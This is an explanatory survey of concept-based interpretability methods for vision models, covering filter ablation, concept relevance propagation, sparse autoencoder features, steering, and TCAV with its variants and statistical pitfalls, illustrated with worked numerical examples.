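Single-filter measurements can miss dependence. Suppose two filters both respond to stripes, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the zebra logit is min(*a*₁ + *a*₂, 1). On a picture where both activations are 1, the logit is 1. Removing either filter lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the logit doesn't change. The gradient is zero because a small change in either activation leaves the sum above 1, so gradient times activation is also zero. But removing both filters lowers the logit to 0. All three single-filter measurements are accurate, yet someone relying on them would wrongly conclude that the zebra logit doesn't depend on the stripe filters.

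Removing filters in groups would address this problem, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 512 filters contains 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples. Zhou and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which at each step removes the filter whose removal most damages a class in the remaining network. Removing five filters this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters had a negligible effect. A greedy search can still miss the two stripe filters in the example, because removing either one alone does little damage.

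Researchers can test every pair of units in a small network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. They found that removing two units together could do more damage than the two separate removals combined. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both units were removed, although it classified them correctly when only one of the two was removed. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy.

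However, accuracy alone cannot establish redundancy. Suppose the logit for "six" exceeds the next highest logit by 3, and each of two units contributes 2 to this lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct, but removing both puts "six" behind by 1 and makes the answer wrong. This accuracy result looks like redundancy, although the units may carry entirely separate evidence whose effects on the lead add up. Measuring logits would distinguish the two cases, because the joint effect of removing the redundant stripe filters is larger than the sum of their separate effects, while here it equals the sum.

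A network's redundancy also depends on how it was trained. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off some filters at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any single one. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing one filter afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most. The layer also had far fewer filters that matched a concept. A small ablation effect may therefore reflect the network's training as much as its reliance on the concept.

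Retraining can also change the effect of removing filters. Meyes and colleagues tested this separately in the two layers of a VGG-19 where ablation had done the most damage. They repeatedly removed a quarter of the layer's filters and then trained the network further. Even with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the network came within 4 percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among its five best guesses. A network may therefore be able to learn to work without filters that it depended on before retraining.

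### Dividing up a decision among filters

Instead of removing filters, one can divide the logit for an image among the filters that contributed to it. This is the approach of Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues developed from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it backwards, layer by layer. If a unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, then a unit *i* in the layer below receives

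*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of all such products arriving at *j*. Suppose the "dog" logit is 4, of which a fur filter supplied 3 and an eye filter 1. Their relevances are then 3 and 1, and each filter passes its share on to the filters that activated it. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

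The older method continues to the pixels and produces a single heatmap that mixes the contributions of all the filters. Concept Relevance Propagation separates these contributions. To locate the evidence for the fur filter, the analyst sets the relevance of the other filters in its layer to zero and then continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to one class through that filter. To see what a filter stands for, the analyst looks at the images in which it had the highest relevance, which may differ from those in which it was most active.

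In the example of the two stripe filters, relevance propagation assigns each filter a relevance of 0.5 because each supplies half of the sum, whereas single ablation and gradient times activation both give zero. The relevances correctly indicate that both filters contributed to the decision. However, they divide up the present decision and do not predict what would happen in an altered network, which is what ablation measures. Removing either filter alone would leave the logit unchanged rather than lower it by 0.5.

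Relevance can also show that filters with similar labels have opposite effects. In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found a group of filters that all responded to buttons and keys. Two responded most strongly to round buttons, and contributed to the answer "remote control" but counted against "laptop computer". A third responded most strongly to keyboard keys and had the opposite effect on both answers. If all three were labelled "button", they would give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses buttons to recognise laptops.

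One of the filters that responded to the watermark on the photograph of a safe also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and several other classes with watermarked photographs. For pumas and spiders' webs, it responded to parts of the objects themselves, the whiskers and the threads. Deleting it to stop the model from using watermarks could therefore make the model worse at recognising pumas and webs. For the same reason, a fall in accuracy after ablating the filter would not by itself show that the model had relied on watermarks.

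*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) aims to follow named concepts from one layer to the next. For each filter, a visualisation program draws the pattern the filter has learned, and the method overlays this drawing on an input image. The network processes the combined image, and an extra module, trained together with the network, rates the image's relevance to each concept on a fixed list. Repeating this for many images gives each filter a series of ratings for each concept. If one concept's ratings at a filter rise and fall with another concept's ratings at a filter in the next layer, the method records a pathway between them. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, one pathway led from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7".

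A pathway is a correlation, so it does not show that the earlier concept produces the later one. The ratings also describe how the whole network handles an altered picture, not what a filter does in an ordinary one. Mu and colleagues therefore tested the pathways by cutting the connections between the filters each pathway joins. In the digit network, accuracy hardly changed at first, which the team attributes to backup pathways carrying similar information. When they had cut nearly 30% of the connections, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut only connections outside the pathways, accuracy was still around 60% after they had removed almost 95% of those connections.

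This is good evidence that the selected connections matter in that network, but the test does not check whether the concept names are right. The results were less clear for a second network, which sorts ten kinds of animals into carnivores and herbivores. Cutting pathways eventually reduced its accuracy to 40%, while the other ways of cutting left it at 60%. Mu and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign that cutting pathways disrupted essential semantic structure. But the two answers occur in a ratio of six to four, so a broken network that always gives the same answer will score 60% if that answer is the more common one and 40% if it is the rarer one. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect only which answer the network gave after the cuts. Both networks were also very small, with three and five convolutional layers.

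### Learned features for vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional filters in their main layers. Each layer represents an image patch as a list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these lists in terms of features that are easier to interpret. In the notation of Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, with slight simplifications, the autoencoder computes

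*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*)) and *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*′

where *h* is the original list of activations, *z* is the list of feature activations, and *ĥ* is an attempt to reconstruct *h* from *z*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the constants *b* and *b*′. There are many more features than numbers in *h*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

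The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each patch with only a few features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Training requires no concept labels, but people still have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

Researchers usually work out what a feature represents as they would for a filter, by looking at the patches where it is most active. This can mislead in a transformer, because every layer mixes information from all over the image. Han and colleagues describe a feature they named "Despair" in CLIP's image network. In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background, although spilled pills elsewhere in the image had activated it. The feature responded only when spilled pills and a frowning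 face appeared together. An analyst who matched the feature to a concept by where it was active, as Network Dissection does with filters, might have labelled it "floor".

To find the patches responsible, they traced the feature's activation back to the input with a version of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. They checked the result with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds patches of the original in order of supposed importance, and records how quickly the feature's activation returns. The activation returned faster with the traced order than with patches ordered by how active the feature was at each one. This held across layers, and tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that were active in the right place. Mostly blank images are unusual inputs, but both orderings were tested on them.

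Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand to see how often the two locations disagreed. Disagreements were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they occurred in about 14% of the features inspected. In this model, the place where a feature is active is therefore usually a fair guide to its cause, but less so in the later layers, which contain the more abstract features. The figure comes from a single model, and the team acknowledges that its judgements were subjective.

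### Steering and ablating sparse features

Researchers can test whether features affect a model's output by increasing or decreasing them while the model runs, which is called steering. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP models that classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. For each image, they increased all its active sparse features by the same factor and added the resulting change to the image's activations. Accuracy improved on nine image datasets, by up to 4.12 points.

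The paper's own algebra shows that this gain reveals little about the features. If *x* is the image's list of activations, *b* is approximately the average over all images, and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the steered activations (before rescaling to the original length) are

*x* + α(*x* − *b*) + αε

where α sets the strength. In other words, steering pushes each image further from the average image, and individual features matter only through the error term. With a perfect autoencoder ε would be zero, and one could get the same result by subtracting the average without using any features at all.

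In a second experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues selected features by looking up images similar to the one being classified. They strengthened the features typical of similar images in the same class and weakened those typical of the others. When they used the true classes of the similar images, accuracy on a set of 100 classes rose by 21.44 points, from 63.96% to 85.40%. They conclude that the features most useful for reconstructing activations need not be the most useful for classification. This may well be right, but the size of the gain is weak evidence for it. A comparison method called CLIP Steering, which also had the true classes, gained 20.16 points on the same images, so most of the improvement probably came from knowing the classes.

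Testing whether a model uses one feature requires changing that feature alone. The autoencoder makes this difficult because its reconstruction is imperfect. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the activations of one CLIP model with reconstructions, its accuracy on a small version of ImageNet fell from 56.64% to 39.49% with the best of three variants. If an analyst removes a feature and passes on the reconstruction of what is left, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the reconstruction.

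Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a design that separates these effects. The convolutional network in the study distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma set one sparse autoencoder feature to zero, reconstructed the activations, and measured the change in the logit of the correct class. Sharma compared the result with a reconstruction that kept every feature, which isolates the damage due to reconstruction, and with one that removed a random feature. Sharma also blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random part of the same photograph.

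Sharma takes the results as evidence that some features are relevant to the classes but do not correspond neatly to single concepts. The ablations covered eight features chosen partly because they were easy to interpret, and only the 50 image patches where each was most active, so they show how the method performs under favourable conditions. Even then, the features' names were uncertain. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but all its strongest examples came from the Boeing 737. If removing it lowers the 737's logit, the network may be using the landing gear or some other part of the aircraft that the feature also detects.

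## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts with a concept that the analyst chooses. The analyst collects pictures of the concept, finds a direction in activation space that corresponds to it, and measures how a class logit responds to a small step in that direction. Ablating filters or sparse features, by contrast, starts with parts of the network, and the analyst has to work out afterwards which concepts they stand for. TCAV doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept doesn't need to have been labelled in the training data.

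### Finding a direction for a concept

To test whether a zebra classifier depends on stripes, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. If the layer is convolutional, the analyst joins the activation maps of all its filters into one long list of numbers, so that each picture is a single point in activation space.

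Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The classifier computes *w* · *a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant, and classifies the point as striped if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two activations and a plane if there are three. The vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Dividing *w* by its length gives the concept activation vector, or CAV, written *v*. If the weights are 4 and −3, the length is 5 and the CAV is (0.8, −0.6). A step along this CAV raises the first activation and lowers the second, and no other step of the same length increases the classifier's result more.

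The classifier is a linear probe, so high accuracy on new pictures is evidence that the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high throughout the network for colours but rose in the upper layers for objects and people. But any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets, so the team also inspected the vectors by eye. They generated images to activate each CAV as strongly as possible, and those for "knitted" and "corgi" resembled knitting and corgis. They also sorted pictures by how well their activations lined up with a CAV. The top three striped pictures for the "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits and ties, so the vector had apparently captured clothing as part of the concept.

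### From a direction to a score

The conceptual sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) · *v*

Here *a* is the set of activations that picture *x* produces, and *h*ₖ is the part of the network that turns them into the logit of class *k*. The gradient ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) lists the logit's rate of change with respect to each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive.

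Suppose a layer has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the zebra logit is *a*₁ × *a*₂, and the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, −0.6). The logit changes at rate *a*₂ when *a*₁ increases, and at rate *a*₁ when *a*₂ increases, so the gradient is (*a*₂, *a*₁). The table gives the sensitivity for four zebra pictures.

| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 |
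| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The mean of all four is 0.15, because the third picture's −1 offsets most of the other three. If that sensitivity were −100, the mean would fall to −24.6 and the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that stripes supply three quarters of the evidence for "zebra", or even that their average effect is positive. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivities, but they chose the share of positive ones because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

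Counting signs also makes low scores hard to interpret. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept scores 0 if its sensitivity is negative for every picture, but also if it is zero for every picture. They suggest replacing each picture's 0 or 1 with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *S* is zero. With α = 1, the four pictures contribute 0.84, 0.66, 0.16 and 0.58, for an average of 0.56. A larger α makes the curve steeper and brings the result closer to the ordinary score. They propose the change mainly because sensitivities near zero make the ordinary score unstable. Another variant, Robust TCAV, puts a threshold of 0.05 on the sensitivities and uses the difference between the two groups' mean activations as its CAV. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies Robust TCAV to models that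 predict where species live.

The same formula gives the gradient sensitivity of a single filter. If each filter in the layer has one activation and *v* is (1, 0), the sensitivity is the first entry of the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with the first filter. For the four pictures, this is 2, 2, 1 and 1. If *v* is (0, 1), the sensitivities are the second filter's rates, 1, 2, 3 and 1. The sensitivity to "striped" is 0.8 times the first filter's rate minus 0.6 times the second's. A filter that produces a map has one coordinate for each position, so *v* needs equal entries at all of them. With 196 positions, a unit vector has entries of 1/14, and the sensitivity is the sum of the filter's gradients divided by 14. Gradient-based scores for filters and concepts are the same measurement along different directions. A CAV's direction has to be estimated from examples, whereas a filter's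 is fixed in advance, though its meaning is uncertain.

The formula also shows why the choice of layer matters. In the last layer before the output, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture. Every picture then has the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Even a direction unrelated to the class has nonzero sensitivity unless it is exactly perpendicular to the class's weights, so a score of 1 in this layer means only that the CAV has a positive component, however small, along those weights.

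In lower layers, the gradient can vary from picture to picture, so intermediate scores are possible. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet-50. The dog classes stood out clearly, and most other classes scored near 50%, as expected for an irrelevant concept. This supports using the method as a rough guide, although the scores depended strongly on the layer probed. *ICON decomposition* (2026) mentions earlier findings that even adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent scores for a concept.

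### Relative CAVs and the significance test

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To distinguish the concepts, the analyst can train the classifier on pictures of one against pictures of the other, instead of random pictures, which produces a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the analyst contrasts each one with all the others together, for instance striped textures with dotted and meshed ones.

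A relative score is less informative than an ordinary one because it shows only which of two concepts favours the class on more pictures. It cannot show that both matter or that neither does. Swapping the concepts reverses the CAV and therefore the sign of every sensitivity. If brown hair scores 0.8 relative to black hair, black hair scores 0.2 relative to brown hair, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero.

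Because even random pictures produce a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They trained the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but a different batch of random pictures each time. Each CAV gives its own TCAV score. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of scores and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. They also halved the usual threshold for significance, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses. If a result does not pass, the analyst discards the CAV. In one layer, for example, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", and the test removed it. More recent work often trains fewer CAVs, and *E-TCAV* (2026) used 30 for each concept.

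With 500 runs, a very small difference can be statistically significant. If the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1, *t* is about 4.5, which would be very unlikely if the true average were 0.5, even though 0.52 is barely different from neutral. The runs are also less independent than the test assumes, because they all use the same concept pictures. If those pictures all show shirts, the 500 CAVs may all point partly towards shirts, and the test would not detect this.

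Comparing scores with 0.5 can also be misleading. In the last layer, an irrelevant concept has a score of 0 or 1. If its CAV stays similar from run to run, nearly all the runs will give the same extreme score, and the test will find a highly significant effect. *Best of both worlds*, co-written by Been Kim, mentions in a footnote that the published TCAV code, unlike the original paper, compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures. That is a more sensible standard, because random directions in the same layer can also have extreme scores.

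Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often the test gives false alarms. They chose pairs that seemed unrelated, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron", and tested them in five layers of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect every time. They then replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" and trains a CAV on the shuffled data to measure how extreme the scores of meaningless directions are. For the textures, this reduced the rate of false alarms from 100% to 60%. When they also replaced the gradient with a longer step along the CAV, the rate fell to 13%, and to zero after they corrected for the number of tests. GoogLeNet may in fact use the colour of aprons, so a few of these alarms may have been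 correct, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a later ImageNet classifier, Inception V3, mostly with relative CAVs. Many results were as expected. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "Siberian husky" for dogsleds, and "striped" for zebras. In every layer where the CAVs passed the test, "striped" scored highest for zebras among the textures they compared.

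More surprisingly, using only 30 pictures of each concept, the team found that "arms" was more important for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work by engineers at Google, who generated pictures that strongly activated a network's dumbbell response. The dumbbells in those pictures had arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone holding one.

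The networks also appeared sensitive to gender and race, although neither was among their labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the scores for "ping-pong ball" supported an earlier report that linked the class to one racial group. The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes had their influence in earlier layers.

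*Best of both worlds* later raised doubts about how to read such findings. It examined the class "basketball" in the last layer of another network, EfficientNet-B3. The TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 for skin tone and 0.85 for perceived gender. On a measure that accounts for effect size, the ball ranked first and the hoop second, while skin tone and gender were indistinguishable from CAVs trained on shuffled labels. A TCAV score of 0.91 can therefore accompany an effect too small to detect by another measure. This does not refute the original findings, which concerned other networks and in part other classes, and the paper warns that its result does not prove that the model is unbiased.

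Most of the original results are convincing only because they are plausible. To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the right class. At 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures, and at 1 in all of them.

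The team tested each network on pictures without captions and used its accuracy as an approximate ground truth for what the network used, since accuracy should stay high only if the network used the image. They compared this accuracy with TCAV scores for two concepts per class. The examples for the image concept were pictures of the class, and the examples for the caption concept were captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

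For cabs, accuracy on pictures without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the caption and sometimes the image. As the captions became less reliable, both accuracy on pictures without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept rose. This is the strongest evidence in the original paper, because the score followed a change that the team produced by altering the training data.

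The team also used two of these networks for the heatmap study described earlier, in which 50 online workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time. Each worker saw heatmaps made with two methods. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. No workers saw TCAV scores, so the study compares how people read heatmaps with how well TCAV scores track accuracy. It shows that these heatmaps conveyed the answer poorly, but doesn't show how well people would do with TCAV scores.

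In the caption experiment, high accuracy without captions shows that a network can do the task from the image alone. However, a network that had learned to use either cue would also pass this test, even if a misleading caption could still change its answer. The captions were also an easy case because they occupied their own part of the picture, so shuffling the other pixels isolated them. Stripes and a zebra's outline cannot be separated this way. The captions were useless for the task in only one of the four networks, the one trained at a noise level of 1, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether TCAV gives a neutral score to a concept that the network encodes but does not use.

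*Best of both worlds* includes a more direct test of this. A small network learned to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy pictures and reached 100% accuracy on new pictures. The bars were red or green, but their colour was unrelated to their orientation. The network still encoded the colour, and the team could train a significant CAV from red to green. Under TCAV's rules, colour had a significant effect on the answer in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only their signs.

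### What a small step can miss

A sensitivity describes only a very small step, so it can be close to zero for a concept that has a large effect. Suppose the strength of "striped" in a picture is *s*, and the zebra logit is 5*s* until *s* reaches 1 and stays at 5 beyond that, where the effect of stripes is saturated. A zebra with bold stripes (*s* = 3) has a sensitivity of zero because slightly more or less stripiness changes nothing, yet removing its stripes would lower the logit from 5 to 0. If seven of ten zebra pictures have bold stripes and three have faint ones, the TCAV score is 0.3. The logit comes entirely from stripes in all ten pictures, but a reader would take this score to mean that stripes mostly count against "zebra".

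The opposite mistake is to read a high sensitivity as a large effect. As the same paper points out, a high sensitivity shows that the prediction would rise if the activations moved along the CAV, but not by how much. The class probability might go from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

Pfau and colleagues replaced the gradient with a finite step. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors, compares the class probability before and after the activations move a distance α along the CAV:

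*s*(*x*) = *p*ₖ(*a* + α*v*) − *p*ₖ(*a*)

In the example with four pictures, a finite step can reverse the result. The arithmetic is simpler if we measure the change in the logit instead of the probability. A step of length α changes the logit *a*₁ × *a*₂ by α*S* − 0.48α². With a step of 0.1, the changes have the same signs as the gradient gives, so the share of positive changes is still 0.75. With a step of 1, the changes are 0.52, −0.08, −1.48 and −0.28, and the share falls to 0.25. Longer steps are also more likely to end at activations that no photograph would produce.

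To find out which measure is better, Pfau and colleagues tested both on a concept they could change directly, the contrast of an image. They took microscope images of lymph nodes and raised the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that a network would learn to treat contrast as a sign of cancer. They then altered the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the network's output changed. Given two images, their method correctly predicted which one's output would change more in 92% of cases, while the TCAV sensitivity was right in 45%, no better than guessing.

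The 45% figure understates TCAV's accuracy because it comes from an early layer. In the three later layers in the paper's appendix, TCAV was right in 68% to 70% of cases and the finite step in 83% to 91%. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to the gradient, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Steps of 0.1, 1 and 10 changed the output by an average of 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002. These changes are proportional to the step, as they would be where the gradient is accurate. Even with a step of 0.1, the finite-step method was right in 81% of cases. Some of its advantage may therefore come from measuring the class probability, whereas the original TCAV uses the logit.

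Another solution is to follow the whole path from a picture without the concept to the actual one. This is the idea of integrated gradients, a method for heatmaps, which *Best of both worlds* applies to concepts. The analyst chooses a baseline *a*′, a set of activations that stands for the absence of information, such as those of a black or white image. The integrated conceptual sensitivity is

ICS = (*a* − *a*′) · *v* × (average of *S* along the straight line from *a*′ to *a*)

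With a baseline of *s* = 0, the sensitivity for the zebra with bold stripes is 5 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 5/3. Multiplying this by the distance, 3, gives 5, which is what the stripes contributed to the logit. The same calculation gives a concept score for a single picture, and averaging over many pictures gives a score for the class. In the experiment with coloured bars, the scores for colour were close to zero, while those for orientation were near 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

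The result depends on the baseline, and no baseline is obviously correct. One option is to subtract the concept from the picture's own activations, so that *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*. The ICS is then the model's output for the picture minus its output after a step of length λ away from the concept. This resembles the method of Pfau and colleagues, except that their step goes towards the concept. The length again has to be chosen. A very small λ gives all concepts small scores, and a very large one can make every direction appear relevant.

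A study with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners tested whether these scores help people predict what a model will do. Participants guessed whether a network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. They were right 69% of the time without any explanation, 65% with concept scores for the zebra class as a whole, and 82% when they also had scores for each picture. The pictures included many borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, and the team acknowledges that such a test may not suit explanations of a whole class. Still, the class-wide scores, which are the only kind TCAV provides, did not help people predict the model's answer for a particular picture.

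### Regions and heatmaps

All of these variants represent a concept as a single direction. Pfau and colleagues found signs that this does not always work. In a second dataset, they replaced the surfaces of clothes with textures such as spirals and zigzags. Their method ordered only 64% of picture pairs correctly, compared with 53% for TCAV. They also measured how consistently a change of texture moved the activations in one direction. The best single direction captured 24% to 44% of the change, depending on the layer, compared with 37% to 84% for contrast in the lymph node images.

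In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain that a good classifier need not represent a concept as a single direction, because it is trained to separate classes, not concepts. Suppose a layer places tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (0, 1) and cows at (1, 0). A straight line can separate any one of these classes from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). The two groups also have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their means gives no direction either.

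Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. A classifier with a curved boundary learns the region from examples with and without the concept. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations lie inside the region. In the example with four animals, the region for "striped" would include the clusters of tigers and zebras, so both classes would have a score of 1.

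This solves the problem of scattered concepts, but TCAR measures only whether the layer encodes pictures of a class as striped. It uses no gradient and does not change the activations, so a high score is not evidence that the model's output is sensitive to stripes. If every zebra picture lies in the striped region, the score is 1 even if the later layers ignore stripes.

ConEx, a method by Elisha and colleagues, uses CAVs to produce heatmaps for named concepts. A language model generates attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program outlines them in the pictures. The team keeps the attributes that appear often enough and together cover enough of the object. For each attribute, the CAV is the difference between the mean activations of 100 segments that show it and 100 segments that show other things. Averaging the CAV over all positions leaves one weight per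 filter. The weighted sum of the filters' activation maps shows where in a new picture the network responds to the concept.

A map of the concept's location does not show whether the concept affects the answer. Elisha and colleagues therefore multiply it by a relevance map for the class, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. They also blank out the region where the concept appears and record the relative fall in the class probability:

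weight = (*p* − *p*₋) / *p*

where *p* is the probability for the original picture and *p*₋ is the probability with the region removed. If the probability of "hornbill" drops from 0.8 to 0.2 without the beak, the beak's weight is 0.75. The final heatmap adds up the maps of all the concepts, each multiplied by its weight. This step measures a real change in the output, as TCAV does not, although blanking out the beak removes its shape along with its colour.

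Elisha and colleagues checked the heatmaps by revealing or hiding pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the class probability rose or fell. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for revealing pixels, where higher is better, and 8.5 for hiding them, where lower is better. The best older method scored 58.0 and 9.5. The improvement is small but consistent across the datasets and networks they tested. The test evaluates only the choice of pixels, so a map that highlighted the right region with the wrong label, such as "yellow beak" instead of "curved beak", would score equally well.

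A separate check measures the cosine of the angle between each CAV and the gradient of the class logit. This is conceptual sensitivity without the effect of the gradient's length, so it has the same limits as any local derivative. ConEx can compute CAVs for vision transformers, but it can't yet produce concept heatmaps for them because self-attention mixes information from different patches.

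## How far scores change when the example images change

Repeating a TCAV test with new random pictures produces a new CAV and often a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept favours the class, while 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect. The concept pictures are also a sample, usually a small one, averaging about 50 per concept in Broden. One can therefore treat the CAV as a random vector, drawn from all the vectors that other samples would have produced, and ask how much those vectors vary.

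### How quickly the vector settles

Each entry of the CAV varies from sample to sample. Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of all the entries:

Var(*v*) = tr Cov(*v*) = Var(*v*₁) + Var(*v*₂) + …

The covariance matrix Cov(*v*) has these variances on its diagonal, and the trace (tr) is their sum. The result is zero only if every sample gives the same vector.

The calculation is easiest when the CAV is the difference between two averages, *v* = *x̄* − *z̄*, where *x̄* is the mean activation of the concept pictures and *z̄* that of *N* random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept pictures fixed, so only *z̄* varies. The variance of an average of *N* independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by *N*, so

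Var(*v*) = tr(Σ) / *N*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random pictures' activations. Doubling *N* halves the variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many pictures.

A CAV from a trained classifier has no such simple formula. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that √*N* × (*v* − *v*∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance, so the variance again falls as 1/*N*. Here *v*∞ is the vector the classifier would reach with unlimited random pictures. The proof requires that the random pictures lie on all sides of the concept's mean in activation space and that very large activations are rare enough. It also assumes, without proof, that the classifier converges to a single limit. That limit depends on the concept pictures, so adding random pictures cannot correct a badly chosen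 concept set.

A picture's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, with the gradient's entries as the weights, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*.

To test the theory on images, Wenkmann and Garreau used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They varied the number of pictures, *N*, from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the procedure ten times. They fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the variance. If the variance followed an exact 1/*N* law, *b* would be 0 and the variance would fall 30-fold over this range. The table gives their curves for one layer and the fall each curve implies.

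| How the CAV is computed | Fitted variance | Fall from *N* = 10 to *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 7-fold |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 1.6-fold |

The paper calls the 1/*N* decline universal, but these curves support that only for the difference of means. With hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV code, nearly all the variance at 300 pictures is in the constant term. The theory concerns very large *N*, so the classifiers may need more pictures before it applies. Randomness in training could also be a cause, although changing the classifier's starting point made little difference in a test on tabular data.

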